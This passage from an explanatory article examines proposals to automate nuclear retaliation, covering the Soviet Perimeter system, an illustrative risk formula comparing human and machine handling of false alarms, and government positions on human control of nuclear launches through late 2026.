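- It could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and agreed to negotiate.

Planning to strike first or moving forces closer to a rival would give that rival more reason to fire on a false alarm. Forces that can survive an attack would let the president wait. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting many American deaths in the enemy's first strike. But automatic retaliation would save those people only if it deterred the attack or destroyed missiles the enemy had not yet fired.

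They also concede that nobody can practise nuclear war the way a program masters Go, by playing it repeatedly. They call AI "no panacea" and say that facing the problem of time matters more to them than choosing this option. They have since argued again for an American dead hand, as Schwartz and Horowitz note.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. The system used command missiles, which would broadcast the launch order directly to the silos and bypass every headquarters in between. Accounts by Podvig and others suggest this sequence:

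1. The leaders issued the preliminary command, which authorised a reserve command post to act if certain conditions were met.
2. Sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. According to *the dead hand* (2009), they monitored heat, ground shock, sound, air pressure and radioactivity.
3. The post established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. If the links to the General Staff still worked, the system stayed dormant, according to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie.
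4. Duty officers in a deeply buried bunker decided whether to launch.

Sources disagree about the last step. Podvig cites Soviet documents about an automatic mode, which the leaders would have switched on during a "threatening period" after warning the enemy. The documents show that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way. But *the dead hand* reports that interviews with former Soviet officials raised the possibility that Perimeter was fully automatic, though some of those officials doubted that it was ever fully deployed. Lowther and McGiffin cite David Hoffman's book, also called *The Dead Hand*, for the claim that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once the leaders had given the order.

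Some of this disagreement may come from the word "automatic", which can also describe a system that transmits an order after a person has decided to send it. Engineers may also have designed an automatic mode that nobody switched on. The documents are better evidence of what the leaders accepted than later memories are, but they don't show how much freedom the bunker officers had, which Podvig says is unknown. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it. The evidence that it now uses AI is weaker, because it comes from media reports.

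Two Soviet insiders, Valery Yarynich and a man named Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter was meant to restrain their own side. In a Wired article quoted in *Perimeter, again*, Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. This explanation fits the Soviet plan to wait for explosions, though insiders have a reason to describe their work favorably.

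Yarynich later doubted the systems he had worked on. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that he thought it "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret, because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it. Secrecy would not have undermined its other purpose, which was to calm Soviet leaders, because they did know about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation acknowledged Perimeter's safeguards but feared that such a system could turn a single accident into a nuclear holocaust. For example, an accidental explosion might coincide with a communications failure after the leaders had activated the system.

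Lowther and McGiffin's system would be more vulnerable to false alarms than Perimeter, which needed real explosions to trigger a launch. Their system would select a response based on its own assessment of incoming weapons, so a convincing false warning alone could make it fire.

### A simple reckoning

A short formula helps to show what the argument depends on. It compares the yearly rate of mistaken or reckless nuclear launches with machines in charge to the rate with people in charge:

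Added yearly risk = *L*(*h* − *m*) + *n* − *p*

- *L* is the number of false alarms that reach the launch decision each year.
- *h* is the chance that people stop a false alarm, and *m* is the chance that a machine does.
- *n* is the yearly rate of launches that machines start for other reasons, such as a software fault.
- *p* is the yearly rate of launches that people start for other reasons, such as a reckless order.

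People let through *L*(1 − *h*) false alarms a year and machines let through *L*(1 − *m*). The first term is the difference between these. Suppose *L* is 0.1 (one false alarm every ten years), *h* is 0.95, *n* is 0.001 and *p* is 0.002.

| | Machine stops 90% of false alarms | Machine stops 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Change from false alarms, *L*(*h* − *m*) | +0.005 | −0.002 |
| Change from other launches, *n* − *p* | −0.001 | −0.001 |
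| Added yearly risk | +0.004 | −0.003 |

In the first column, automation adds an average of one launch every 250 years, and in the second it prevents one about every 330 years. Automation breaks even with human control when the machine stops 94 percent of false alarms. The machine can be slightly worse than people at this and still break even because, in the example, it starts fewer launches for other reasons.

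All these inputs are illustrative, and only *L* and *h* have much historical evidence behind them. Counting every American threat assessment conference from around 1980 would put *L* well above 0.1, while counting only alarms that reached the president could put it well below.

The evidence on *h* is even more divided. About 29 of 30 Soviet command centres ignored the mistaken alert order, while only about a third of *Nuclear Biscuit* players held fire when told that the alarm might be false. A machine that stops 90 percent would add about 0.006 launches a year if we use the Soviet figure, but prevent almost 0.06 if we use the players' figure. Neither group faced a real launch decision, so both figures are poor estimates of *h*.

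The other three inputs are close to guesswork. People have gone 81 years without a nuclear attack, but that record is compatible with any value of *p* up to nearly 4 percent a year. No country is known to have let a machine make the launch decision, so there is no operating record for *m* or *n*. At one real alarm every ten years, it would take a thousand years to collect a hundred for measuring *m*. Engineers could simulate alarms much faster, but only the kinds they had thought of.

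### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits what supporters see as automation's main benefit, which is deterring deliberate attacks. If an automatic system reduced the annual probability of such an attack by 0.004, that would cancel the added risk in the table's first column. Nobody knows the size of this effect either. An enemy that feared a malfunction might also put its own forces on higher alert.

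The formula also treats each alarm as independent of the others. A different officer may be on duty when a fault recurs, but a program that mistakes sunlit clouds for missiles will probably do so every time until someone corrects it. Every copy of the program will make the same mistake. If two rival countries both automated retaliation, one error could start a war, because a mistaken launch by one system would be a real attack on the other country, whose system would retaliate as designed.

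An automated launch rule deters an enemy only if the enemy knows it, as Yarynich argued about Perimeter, but a known rule is easier to exploit. An attacker could keep a strike just below the size that triggers a response. A third country or a terrorist group could imitate the trigger to start a war between two other countries. Human decision-makers are less predictable, which weakens a threat but also makes them harder to manipulate precisely.

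Automation could also remove time for diplomacy. In October 1962 Kennedy approved a strike in advance in case a U-2 was shot down over Cuba. When one was, he put off the strike, and the crisis ended the next day. A machine following his earlier instructions would have attacked. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal relies on the same kind of advance decision, and a president making it could not know what negotiations might be under way when the machine carried it out.

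### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government has publicly proposed handing the launch decision to a computer. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls this nonbinding consensus encouraging, but warns that AI elsewhere in nuclear command may give leaders false confidence in their information. The American defence act for fiscal year 2025 also states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

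Nuclear powers have been less willing to accept rules written by others. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI (United Nations; UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). All the nuclear weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). The United States voted against it (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

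The armed forces are using more AI around the launch decision. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026).

Congress has considered a firmer rule. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would prohibit AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Four members of Congress from both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, as a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses involving military AI. Cooper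 and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) reports that the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October. A week later the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits on AI.

Talks between Washington and Beijing have continued under Donald Trump. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed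 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions than the Lima statement but requires less of the people involved. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds would count as involved, and arguably a president who chose a response years earlier and left a computer to carry it out would too. The Senate draft would probably prohibit Lowther and McGiffin's system, but a program could still produce the warning and rank the options that the president sees.

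The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. They could promise, for instance, that no computer able to order a launch will hold the codes that unlock the weapons, and that officers will always have sensor data that has not passed through an AI system. A rival could hardly verify either promise without access to the secret command system, but each government could have independent inspectors test its own system.
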